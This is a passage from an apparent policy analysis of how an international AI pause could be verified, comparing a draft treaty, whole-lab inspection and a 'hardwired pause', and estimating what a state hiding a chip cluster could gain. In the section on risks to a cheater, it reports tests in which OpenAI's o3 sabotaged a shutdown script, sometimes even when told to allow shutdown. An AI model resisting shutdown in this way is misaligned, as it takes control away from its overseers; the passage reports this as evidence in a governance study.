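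A disaster could change this quickly. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the Hindustan Times that concrete joint steps might need "some accident or crisis". Two frightened leaders might then agree within days to stop, but they could not develop and test a verification system that fast. If Harris is right that the technology does not yet exist, its absence would then be the main obstacle.

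## Engineering studies of how AI limits could be checked

Jeremie Harris claims that the technology to verify an AI pause does not exist, which is true of some methods but not of others. Monitors would need to know how many AI chips exist, where they are, what the declared chips are doing, and whether prohibited research continues elsewhere. Governments could start counting chips with sales records and human inspectors. It is much harder to tell what a chip is computing without seeing its owner's secrets, or to find a few researchers working on better algorithms.

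The difficulty also depends on what an agreement limits. Developers train a large model on many chips working together for months, then run the finished model to answer users' questions, which is called inference. Verifying an agreement that stops training but allows inference requires telling the two apart on the same machines. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that if dangerous models already exist, rules on training matter less and governments would have to control inference as well.

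### Three designs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute put its proposal into treaty language in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations by chips), and bans using more than 10²³ to train an existing model further (post-training). States must report smaller runs, down to 10²² operations, before the runs begin. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept at a declared, monitored site. States have 120 days to move these clusters to such sites, and must then update their registers at least every 90 days.

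Sixteen H100s at full speed would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could not quickly exceed the main limit. But it could reach the post-training limit in 73 days. The drafters call their numbers guesses and would let the treaty's agency change them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe the institute's design would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could weaken it.

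Whole-lab inspection would put American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that they question staff, examine the hardware, and read but not change internal messages, code and records of computing jobs. Companies already keep most of these records for their own use. Inspectors could check several kinds of rule, such as a limit on post-training or a ban on AI systems that do AI research on their own, though the article sets no numerical thresholds.

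Under this design, inspectors would learn trade secrets. The argument for accepting this is that such secrets already leak through hackers, spies and staff who change jobs. This argument is more persuasive for commercial methods than for military work on the same computers, because the risk of exposing military work could make a government refuse all access. The United States rejected the biological weapons protocol partly to protect its secrets.

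In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", which would replace chips that can train models with chips that can only run them. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. Factories would switch to making these inference-only chips, which restrict the operations that training needs and could run only approved models. Owners would phase out their existing chips as replacements arrived. The plan aims to stop anyone from training new frontier models for about ten years, and assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can be confident that the other has. In Mint, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen say that the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes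 more efficient.

| | Draft treaty | Whole-lab inspection | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training above 10²⁴ operations, post-training above 10²³, and some research | Whatever the governments choose | Making and keeping training-capable chips |
| What monitors watch | Clusters above 16 H100s | Staff, records and machines at leading companies | Chip factories and the existing stock of chips |
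| Timescale | 120 days to gather the clusters | No timetable, but could allow "many years of delay" | About ten years |
| Limits its authors state | Thresholds are guesses, and AI advances could weaken it | Needs separate chip tracking to find hidden projects | Needs a thorough chip census, and may miss training on a single computer |

The designs also differ in how small a violation they are meant to catch. Fithian says any discussion of verification has to start with the scale of violation that would matter, which is the reasoning behind the old "adequate" standard. He estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its leading model. The draft treaty's threshold is about 6,000 times smaller than that. Its drafters want a wide margin because nobody knows how much more progress it would take to produce superintelligence.

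A wide margin means many more sites to watch. Suppose 50,000 universities, hospitals and companies own clusters above the threshold and 1 per cent of them make an innocent mistake in their declarations. The agency would have 500 discrepancies to explain. Routine visits could settle many of them, but the draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

### Counting the chips

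New chips are the easiest to count because so few companies can make them. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. According to Mint, shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from a single German company, Zeiss. Fithian thinks China has come closest to making everything at home but still needs foreign components. The draft treaty would have inspectors follow each new chip from the factory to its declared site, and would halt production wherever they could not.

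Chips bought before an agreement are a bigger problem. Fithian expects these purchases to have left long paper trails, since businesses record such expensive items and report them to the tax authorities to claim deductions. AI Frontiers proposes requiring the leading producers to hand over their sales records, comparing the total with the chips each side declares, and checking the result against satellite images and electricity use. But a seller's records may be complete and still give the wrong destination, as prosecutors allege happened in the Singapore server case.

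Even a small error in the inventory could matter. If ten million AI chips exist and the count is wrong by 1 per cent, 100,000 chips are unaccounted for. That is half the number in the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI ran in March 2025, and close to the number Fithian gives for training Astra. The missing chips might be broken, scattered among thousands of owners or the result of clerical mistakes, but a suspicious government could not rule out that a rival had put them all in one building.

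Random counting errors mostly cancel out when many sites report. If 1,000 sites each hold 10,000 chips, and each site's count is typically off by 100 in either direction, the total is typically off by only about 3,200 chips, or 0.03 per cent. Errors in the same direction add up. If every site wrote off 1 per cent of its chips as scrap and nobody checked, 100,000 chips would be missing from the total. For this reason, the draft treaty counts broken chips as working ones until its agency has certified their destruction.

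The case for the hardwired pause depends on a much smaller error. Krueger (2026), one of its authors, writes in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that the group's analysis suggests governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. In the example, that would leave fewer than 10,000 unaccounted for. At the pace of Astra's training, 10,000 chips of the same kind would need three to five years to do the same work. A census that found 99 per cent of chips could therefore miss a whole frontier project, while one that found 99.9 per cent could miss only a slow one. But Krueger's figure is a forecast of what a census could achieve, and his co-authors warn in Mint that states might not sustain the pause unless the census is comprehensive enough.

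Inspectors can check declared chips by sampling. If a state has secretly removed 1 per cent of the chips on its register, checking 300 serial numbers at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If it has removed 0.1 per cent, inspectors need to check about 3,000 for the same chance, which is still a modest amount of work. This method works only if the state cannot pass off other hardware as the missing chips, and it cannot detect chips that were never registered.

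### The chance of finding a covert cluster

Neither the draft treaty nor AI Frontiers estimates the chance of finding a covert cluster, a group of AI chips that a state runs without declaring them. Gan's model of an AI pause includes a probability of detection, but he derived it from an assumed cost of monitoring, not from any search for real clusters. Krueger's 99.9 per cent is the share of all chips that governments could locate, not their chance of finding the rest if a state had deliberately hidden them.

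A useful estimate of the chance of detecting a cluster would depend on the cluster's size. An H100 chip draws about 0.7 kilowatts, or roughly twice that with its share of the servers and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 would need about 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 average American homes use. A cluster of 10,000 would need 14 megawatts, about what a large factory might use, and 16 chips would need about 22 kilowatts. Satellite images and electricity data offer a real chance of noticing the largest clusters but very little help in finding clusters near the draft treaty's threshold.

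Informants may help more with the smaller ones. The draft would protect people who report violations and offer asylum to them and their families. If each person who knows about a secret project has a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing it in any year, a project known to 500 people would have a 39 per cent chance of exposure within one year and 63 per cent within two.

The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that even a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of each informed worker speaking out may be too optimistic. If the whole programme was as secretive as the institute that cleared 30 of its 4,200 employees, about 460 of the 65,000 staff knew its purpose. At that rate, the chance that all of them would stay silent for 15 years was about one in a thousand. Yet almost 18 years passed between the decision to expand the programme and Pasechnik's defection. People in an AI project may find it easier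 to send evidence abroad than Soviet scientists did, but a government can also choose staff who don't want to send any.

Under the draft treaty, a challenge inspection to test a suspicion requires a majority of the agency's 15-member Executive Council, a lower threshold than in the test ban treaty. The suspected state must grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search vehicles as they leave. A state could switch off its computers in that time but would struggle to remove thousands of them unseen. But if intelligence had narrowed the search to 100 sites, inspecting 20 of them at random would give only a one in five chance of including the right one.

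### What the declared chips are doing

Sampled recomputation would check a data centre's account of its own work. The operator records its jobs, and a verifier picks some at random, reruns them on trusted chips and compares the results. If 1 per cent of the records are false, 300 reruns have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. The verifier has to allow for small differences, because chips of different types may round numbers differently. If it allows too little, it will wrongly flag honest operators.

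The records might also omit some computation. Lui (2026) notes in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that such checks would need to be combined with measures to account for undeclared computation. If the records of a data centre with 100,000 chips account for only 90 per cent of its computing capacity, the rest is equivalent to 10,000 chips. A 0.1 per cent error in the ten-million-chip inventory would involve the same number of chips, but the unexplained capacity is in a building that inspectors already visit.

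An operator might instead protect its secrets with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that it ran a permitted model but does not reveal the model or the data. Lui distinguishes inference-only checks, which confirm that chips are running only approved models, from checks that training stays within a limit. She thinks the training checks are arguably more demanding but would let some training continue, and she cautions against putting nearly all technical and political effort into inference-only checks. The draft treaty needs both kinds because it permits small training runs.

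Simpler measures rely on a physical difference between training and inference. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while inference can usually run on much smaller groups. The draft would therefore let inspectors restrict the connections between chips and measure their power use, heat and network traffic. Fithian says researchers have already done a lot of work on such tools, but expects it to take some time "before they're really solid." AI Frontiers describes sceptics' worry that a determined state could tamper with the hardware or fake its workloads. It argues that human inspectors remove the need for devices that could prevent this, and does not claim that current devices could.

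Human inspectors can ask questions that a sensor cannot, such as why a team needed 5,000 chips for a month. They could also check an engineer's answer against messages and code written long before the visit. But the host company keeps those records, and a government could prepare them in advance, just as Soviet hosts lied to the experts who visited their biological facilities in 1991.

If the methods for checking what chips are doing prove inadequate, the draft treaty requires the owner to switch the chips off, with inspections or other approved methods used to confirm that they stay off. Confirming that a machine has no power is much easier than working out what it is computing. Immature technology therefore need not prevent an agreement, but it would make one more burdensome, because people would lose the use of whatever those chips had been running.

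The hardwired pause avoids much of the problem by making the chip unsuitable for training. Such chips already exist in some form. TrendForce (2026) reports that vendors such as Taalas store a model's weights in read-only memory on the chip, which greatly reduces power consumption. Those who proposed the pause write in Mint that these chips have had limited commercial appeal because developers replace their models so often, and that a pause would remove this drawback. These products show that companies can build the hardware, but they are weaker evidence that no government could adapt it for training, since customers who want to save electricity have no reason to try.

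### Research outside the declared sites

A few people with a small number of chips may discover a better way to train models, and satellites could not detect their work. The draft treaty would ban or control research that makes AI more capable or its development more efficient, as well as research into training on widely scattered computers. The treaty's agency would interview researchers, track where they live and work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters cite David Luan as evidence that this group of researchers is small. Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

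A government could probably keep track of 150 of its own citizens, but a foreign agency would find this much harder if that government were helping them hide. The number may also fall as AI systems take over more of the research, which is one way the advances that worry Scher and colleagues could weaken the agreement. Like inspectors under the failed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, the auditors would often have to judge the purpose of work that also had permitted uses.

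Whole-lab inspection would reveal much about research at the companies both sides declared, but little about an undeclared government laboratory. AI Frontiers argues that a country that refused inspection would struggle to hide its projects or protect them from theft and sabotage. That may be true of a large project with many suppliers, but a small team without outside network connections would give spies less to find.

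The hardwired pause proposal accepts a larger gap. According to the proposal, it may be impossible to detect someone training a small model on a single computer. The shortage of training-capable chips would keep a secret discovery from producing a frontier model, at least until more efficient methods reduced the number of chips required. Researchers could still use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work in internationally governed "scientific preserves".

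### If a state expels the monitors

A state can also withdraw from an agreement openly and use the chips it had declared. *AI breakout time* suggests designing a pause around how long this would take. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran took the same approach, restricting uranium enrichment so that Iran would need longer to produce enough material for a bomb. The paper attributes that deal's collapse to political pressures that had little to do with this mechanism. Political pressure could end an AI agreement too, which is why breakout time matters.

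Fithian estimates that Astra took around 500,000 chip-months, or 100,000 chips for five months. A state with a million training-capable chips in declared sites could in principle repeat that work in two weeks, but in practice it would take longer because the state would need time to prepare and could not divide the work perfectly. States keep these chips under both the draft treaty and whole-lab inspection, so if one withdrew, the others would know at once but might have only weeks or months to respond.

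The hardwired pause would lengthen that period as owners gave up their old chips. A state that left after the phase-out would have to use a hidden stock or build new training-capable chips, and could not do so quickly. The protection would be weakest at the start. Until factories could supply enough replacements, the plan would depend on the same registers and checks on chip use as the draft treaty.

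### Which tools are ready

| Tool | State of development in late 2026 | What must happen before an agreement can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | Companies already keep them | Producers in several countries must share them, and investigators must trace resales |
| Inspectors with access to company records | Needs no new technology | Both governments must accept the access |
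| Inference-only chips | Commercial versions exist | Factories must make them in large numbers, and experts must test whether a state could adapt them |
| Sampled recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs | In development | Engineers must show that they work across whole data centres whose owners try to deceive them |
| International monitoring of researchers | On paper | States must create the agency and agree on which research to restrict |

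The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, supports starting work on verification now, though it is unsure whether the benefits of pacing AI development would outweigh its costs. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that IFP's preferred approach to pacing would be impossible without preparation now. Their recommendations include faster development of verification technology for parties that distrust each other. The full IFP report also recommends that countries with national AI institutes build technical capacity for verification together.

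In the emergency Harris imagines, two presidents would have to rely on whatever checks were ready that week. They could order their largest known data centres to shut down and let each other's inspectors confirm the machines were off. A register of smaller clusters would take months, since even the draft treaty allows 120 days. Neither side could rule out a covert cluster in the meantime, but each would know that the other's biggest declared sites had stopped.

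## What a cheater could gain from weakly verified AI limits

Inspectors could easily miss a few thousand hidden AI chips, so the safety of an AI limit depends on what a state could do with those chips. A state that secretly tests a small nuclear device learns something about its weapons, but it still has to build warheads and missiles to change the military balance, and other governments can watch much of that work. Critics of AI limits fear that a single undetected AI project could give a state an irreversible advantage.

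### Why one hidden project might be decisive

Their argument starts from the possibility that AI progress compounds. A model that was good enough at AI research could help build a better one, which would then do the research faster. The best models' scores on an index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, have risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a seven-month lead equals about 8 points. If automated research doubled the pace, the same seven-month lead would equal about 16 points.

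An AI cheater can also copy a finished model at almost no cost, whereas a nuclear cheater has to manufacture each extra warhead. The weights of the largest openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Each running copy still needs chips, though Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. If a copy needed eight, a hidden cluster of 2,000 could run 250 at once. To run more, the cheater would have to move the model into its declared data centres and pass it off as a permitted one.

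The side that keeps the agreement meanwhile gives up its lead. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that "going as quickly as possible is the only plausible way to maintain technical overmatch". Anthropic favours a coordinated slowdown and, according to a summary published by Fudan University, warned that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a joint one.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview model offers some evidence of what a lead in AI can bring. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser, although according to Dodge and Hochberg, independent reviewers reported that only about 198 had been checked by hand. A state that alone had such a model could do a great deal of damage. But Anthropic gave defenders access first, so they had time to fix the flaws before others built similar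 models.

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, yet this lead has not given the United States decisive power over China. A single violation could therefore be decisive only if future leads are worth much more than past ones.

### The gap in models and computing

The estimated gap between American and Chinese models depends on the measure. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the best American and Chinese models were 2.7 per cent apart. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months and quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who put the American lead at six to nine months. These figures are compatible,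 since a small difference in scores can take months to close.

The gap in computing is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, or roughly seven to one. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* gives 75 and 15 per cent, or five to one, while 80,000 Hours gives about sixteen to one. China's own production will not close the gap soon, as Epoch AI expects Huawei, the Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

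Smuggling makes China's total uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Much of the range comes from uncertainty about the share of smuggling that investigators discover, for which Epoch AI assumed a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion. Smuggled chips would suit a covert cluster because, as Barnett points out, they may have left no formal records to trace.

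A cheater's progress also depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer after training, and *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that such techniques can achieve frontier abilities with no extra training. A cheater might therefore need even less training than the efficiency estimates imply.

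### How long a covert cluster would need

Suppose an agreement stops frontier training and one state hides a cluster with one-fiftieth of the compute used for the last frontier model. The state can match that model once training has become 50 times more efficient, which takes log 50 / log *g* years if efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to match, with 1/50 of the frontier's compute | Years to match, with 1/10 |
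|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 9.6 | 5.7 |
| 3-fold | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 10-fold | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 60-fold | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on about 100,000 chips. One-fiftieth of that would be 2,000 chips of the same kind. A cluster that size would draw perhaps three megawatts if each chip used as much power as an H100. The smuggled stock could supply enough chips for many such clusters.

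The example assumes that the cheater begins with the best methods, trains for as long as the original developer did, never enlarges its cluster and uses no chips for experiments. If it used half its chips for experiments, the time needed to catch up would rise to 4.2 years with threefold gains and 2.0 years with tenfold gains. If its methods were seven months out of date at the start, it would need up to seven months more. If its cluster doubled every year, the time needed with threefold gains would fall to 2.2 years.

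The most important assumption is that efficiency keeps improving. Past gains came from a worldwide industry that ran huge numbers of experiments and published some of the results. A limit on research would slow these gains, and the 1.5-fold row shows how much difference that could make. Barnett, who works at the institute behind the draft treaty, thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

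Without them, even permitted training would eventually defeat the agreement. The draft treaty's limit is about 6,000 times below Astra's training run. Unless the treaty's agency lowered that limit, a developer staying within it could match Astra after 7.9 years if training efficiency tripled each year, or after 3.8 years if it rose tenfold each year.

A limit on AI lets a cheater with a small cluster of fixed size catch up, because the other side has stopped. Without an agreement, the cheater would never catch up, because the leading companies would apply the same improved methods to far more chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*.

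But without an agreement, China would not have to rely on a small hidden cluster. If past lags continue, its companies will match today's American frontier in about seven months. In the example, a cheating China needs 1.7 to 3.6 years, so the limit delays such models in China even though China breaks it. The United States loses its lead, because without the limit it would have built better models by then. A government could accept that result only if it feared the technology more than falling behind China.

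### What could go wrong for the cheater

Supporters of a limit reply that a cheater also risks losing control of its own AI. Some evidence suggests this danger is real. Dodge and Hochberg describe tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model, in 79 of 100 runs, sabotaged a script that would have shut it down. When researchers told the model to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven of 100 runs. These tests were contrived, but a small secret team that relied on AI systems to do its research would have trouble noticing such behaviour.

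Fear of its own models would probably deter a cheater only late in its project. Until it catches up with the old frontier, it is building models about as capable as ones others have already run, so it can expect to survive. The new danger begins when it goes past that frontier, and even then, as RAND's model shows, fear does little to restrain a state that cares mainly about being first.

The covert project might also stall. Epoch AI's index rose steadily during years when the leading companies were adding chips very quickly, which a hidden cluster could not do. Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier with far less computing, but they were following more advanced companies. Dodge and Hochberg say DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models. A cheater that had matched the frozen frontier would have no better models to copy.

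Automated research could weaken this reply more than any of the others. A model that can do AI research could improve training methods while running on existing chips, so a small project would no longer need many scientists. Fist and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automating AI research, but are less sure how much this would speed up progress in AI capabilities. The index has risen in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign that progress is already compounding. This is only weakly reassuring, because a change in pace might become visible only after it had begun.

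### Whether the other side could recover

If a government discovers the project, it can resume its own training with far more chips. The cheater's advantage then lies in the methods it has developed in secret. If those methods improved threefold each year, they would be nine times better after two years, but the other side has 50 times the chips, so it could still put 5.6 times as much effective computing into training. If they improved tenfold each year, they would be 100 times better, and the other side would have only half the cheater's effective computing even after resuming all its training.

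A single hidden team is unlikely to make tenfold gains a year unless AI does much of the research. A gain of 1.5-fold a year seems more plausible for a small team working alone, and at that rate the other side would have 22 times as much effective computing after two years. Whether late detection is tolerable or disastrous therefore depends largely on how much of the research AI does.

A research limit makes the cheater depend on its own discoveries, but it also stops the complying side from improving its methods. If research stayed legal and open, the cheater would catch up with the old frontier sooner, but the complying side would know the same methods and could pull well ahead again within one long training run. A research limit is safer than open research when covert research is slow, but could be more dangerous if automation made covert research fast.

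Resuming AI development also takes time, and leaders must be willing to do it. Fithian's estimate for Astra implies four to six months for the main training run alone, and the cheater would keep working during those months. Barnett expects that leaders worried enough to stop their own AI development would also be worried enough to enforce the agreement, with an attack in extreme cases. In Gan's model, such leaders would rather not restart. Both could be right, since a frightened leader might prefer sanctions or an attack to a new race.

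The leader could instead hold something in reserve, such as idle chips, a team that keeps its skills or a model more capable than any it has released. If the agreement permits inference, the leader's existing models are already a large reserve. A cheater that matched them on 2,000 chips would face a rival running equally good models on millions. The reserve would protect the leader less against a clearly better model, and spies could steal a stored model. China would also object to any reserve that only the United States could keep.

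### Agreements that reduce the reward

A short agreement limits how far a hidden project can get before governments reconsider. If a cheater's effective computing secretly grew tenfold each year, the complying side would still have five times as much after one year, but only half as much after two. A one-year agreement that both sides must renew is therefore much safer than a ten-year one with the same verification. It also brings less benefit, because safety researchers get less time and a government that expects the agreement to lapse may prepare for the next race instead of slowing down.

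Governments could also introduce limits in stages, beginning with rules that are easy to check and that a cheater would gain little by breaking. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes something similar within the United States. Companies would first stop improving frontier models, for example by devoting all their computing to serving customers, until the government had measures under which training could resume. Fist and colleagues would wait until automated research crossed a threshold of severe risk and then encourage companies to shift resources to safer work. Nicolas Miailhe, writing in The Korea Times, wants the slowdown first because it would allow time to build verification against covert development.

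Phasing in limits lets the leader test the monitors before it gives up much, but waiting is risky. Barnett argues that nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late, and that better training methods and dangerous models are almost impossible to take back once they exist. The number of untraced chips may also grow during the delay, so early steps would have to include counting chips, even if they did not yet restrict training.

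If both sides keep their training chips in declared, monitored centres, each can resume training quickly after discovering a hidden project. The hardwired pause slows breakout but gives up most of that capacity.

Mint argues that a cheater would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go significantly beyond Astra, and would have to convince the world that the chips were doing profitable inference. It accepts that hiding would become easier as training grew more efficient. A project that needs 300,000 chips today would need about 33,000 in two years if efficiency tripled each year, and 3,000 if it rose tenfold each year. The protection therefore depends on slowing efficiency gains as well as replacing chips.

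Governments could also agree in advance how to respond to a violation. For example, if one state refused inspectors for 30 days, the other could resume training up to a stated scale. This would make punishment more certain and reduce the chance that a small or mistaken accusation ends the agreement. The United States and China are far from such an arrangement. Even the incident channel they discussed in September 2026 was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

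### Which AI limits can tolerate weak verification

| Limit | What a cheater could gain | Is weak verification tolerable? |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying the other side of AI incidents | Very little | Yes |
| No very large training runs for a year, with chips kept ready | Part of the way to the old frontier | Yes, while covert research is slow |
| No very large training runs for many years, with no capacity to resume | Possibly a lasting lead | No |
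| No use of AI to automate AI research | Faster progress on few chips | No |
| Deletion of a dangerous model that already exists | All of the model's abilities at once | No |

Monitors are most likely to detect the largest training runs, and a missed run is least dangerous when the other side can quickly resume its own training. A weakly verified limit on these runs could therefore be worth having even if a cluster of 2,000 chips could go undetected. The limit would no longer be safe if automated research began to produce rapid gains on clusters that small.

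A ban on automated research is much harder to check, because it restricts how states use models they may already have. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that would scan all model inputs and outputs for signs of forbidden research. It concludes that such scanning could give high confidence only if monitors covered virtually all the relevant clusters, since running a model takes relatively few chips. Within months, a state that obeyed the ban could fall behind one that cheated, without learning why.

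A promise to delete a model is the hardest to verify because developers make many copies during ordinary training, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A government that trusted a rival's promise and deleted its own only copy might be left defenceless against the same model. If it kept enough capacity to defend itself, the promise could still help by discouraging the rival from using the model openly, but the government would have to plan as though the rival had kept a copy.
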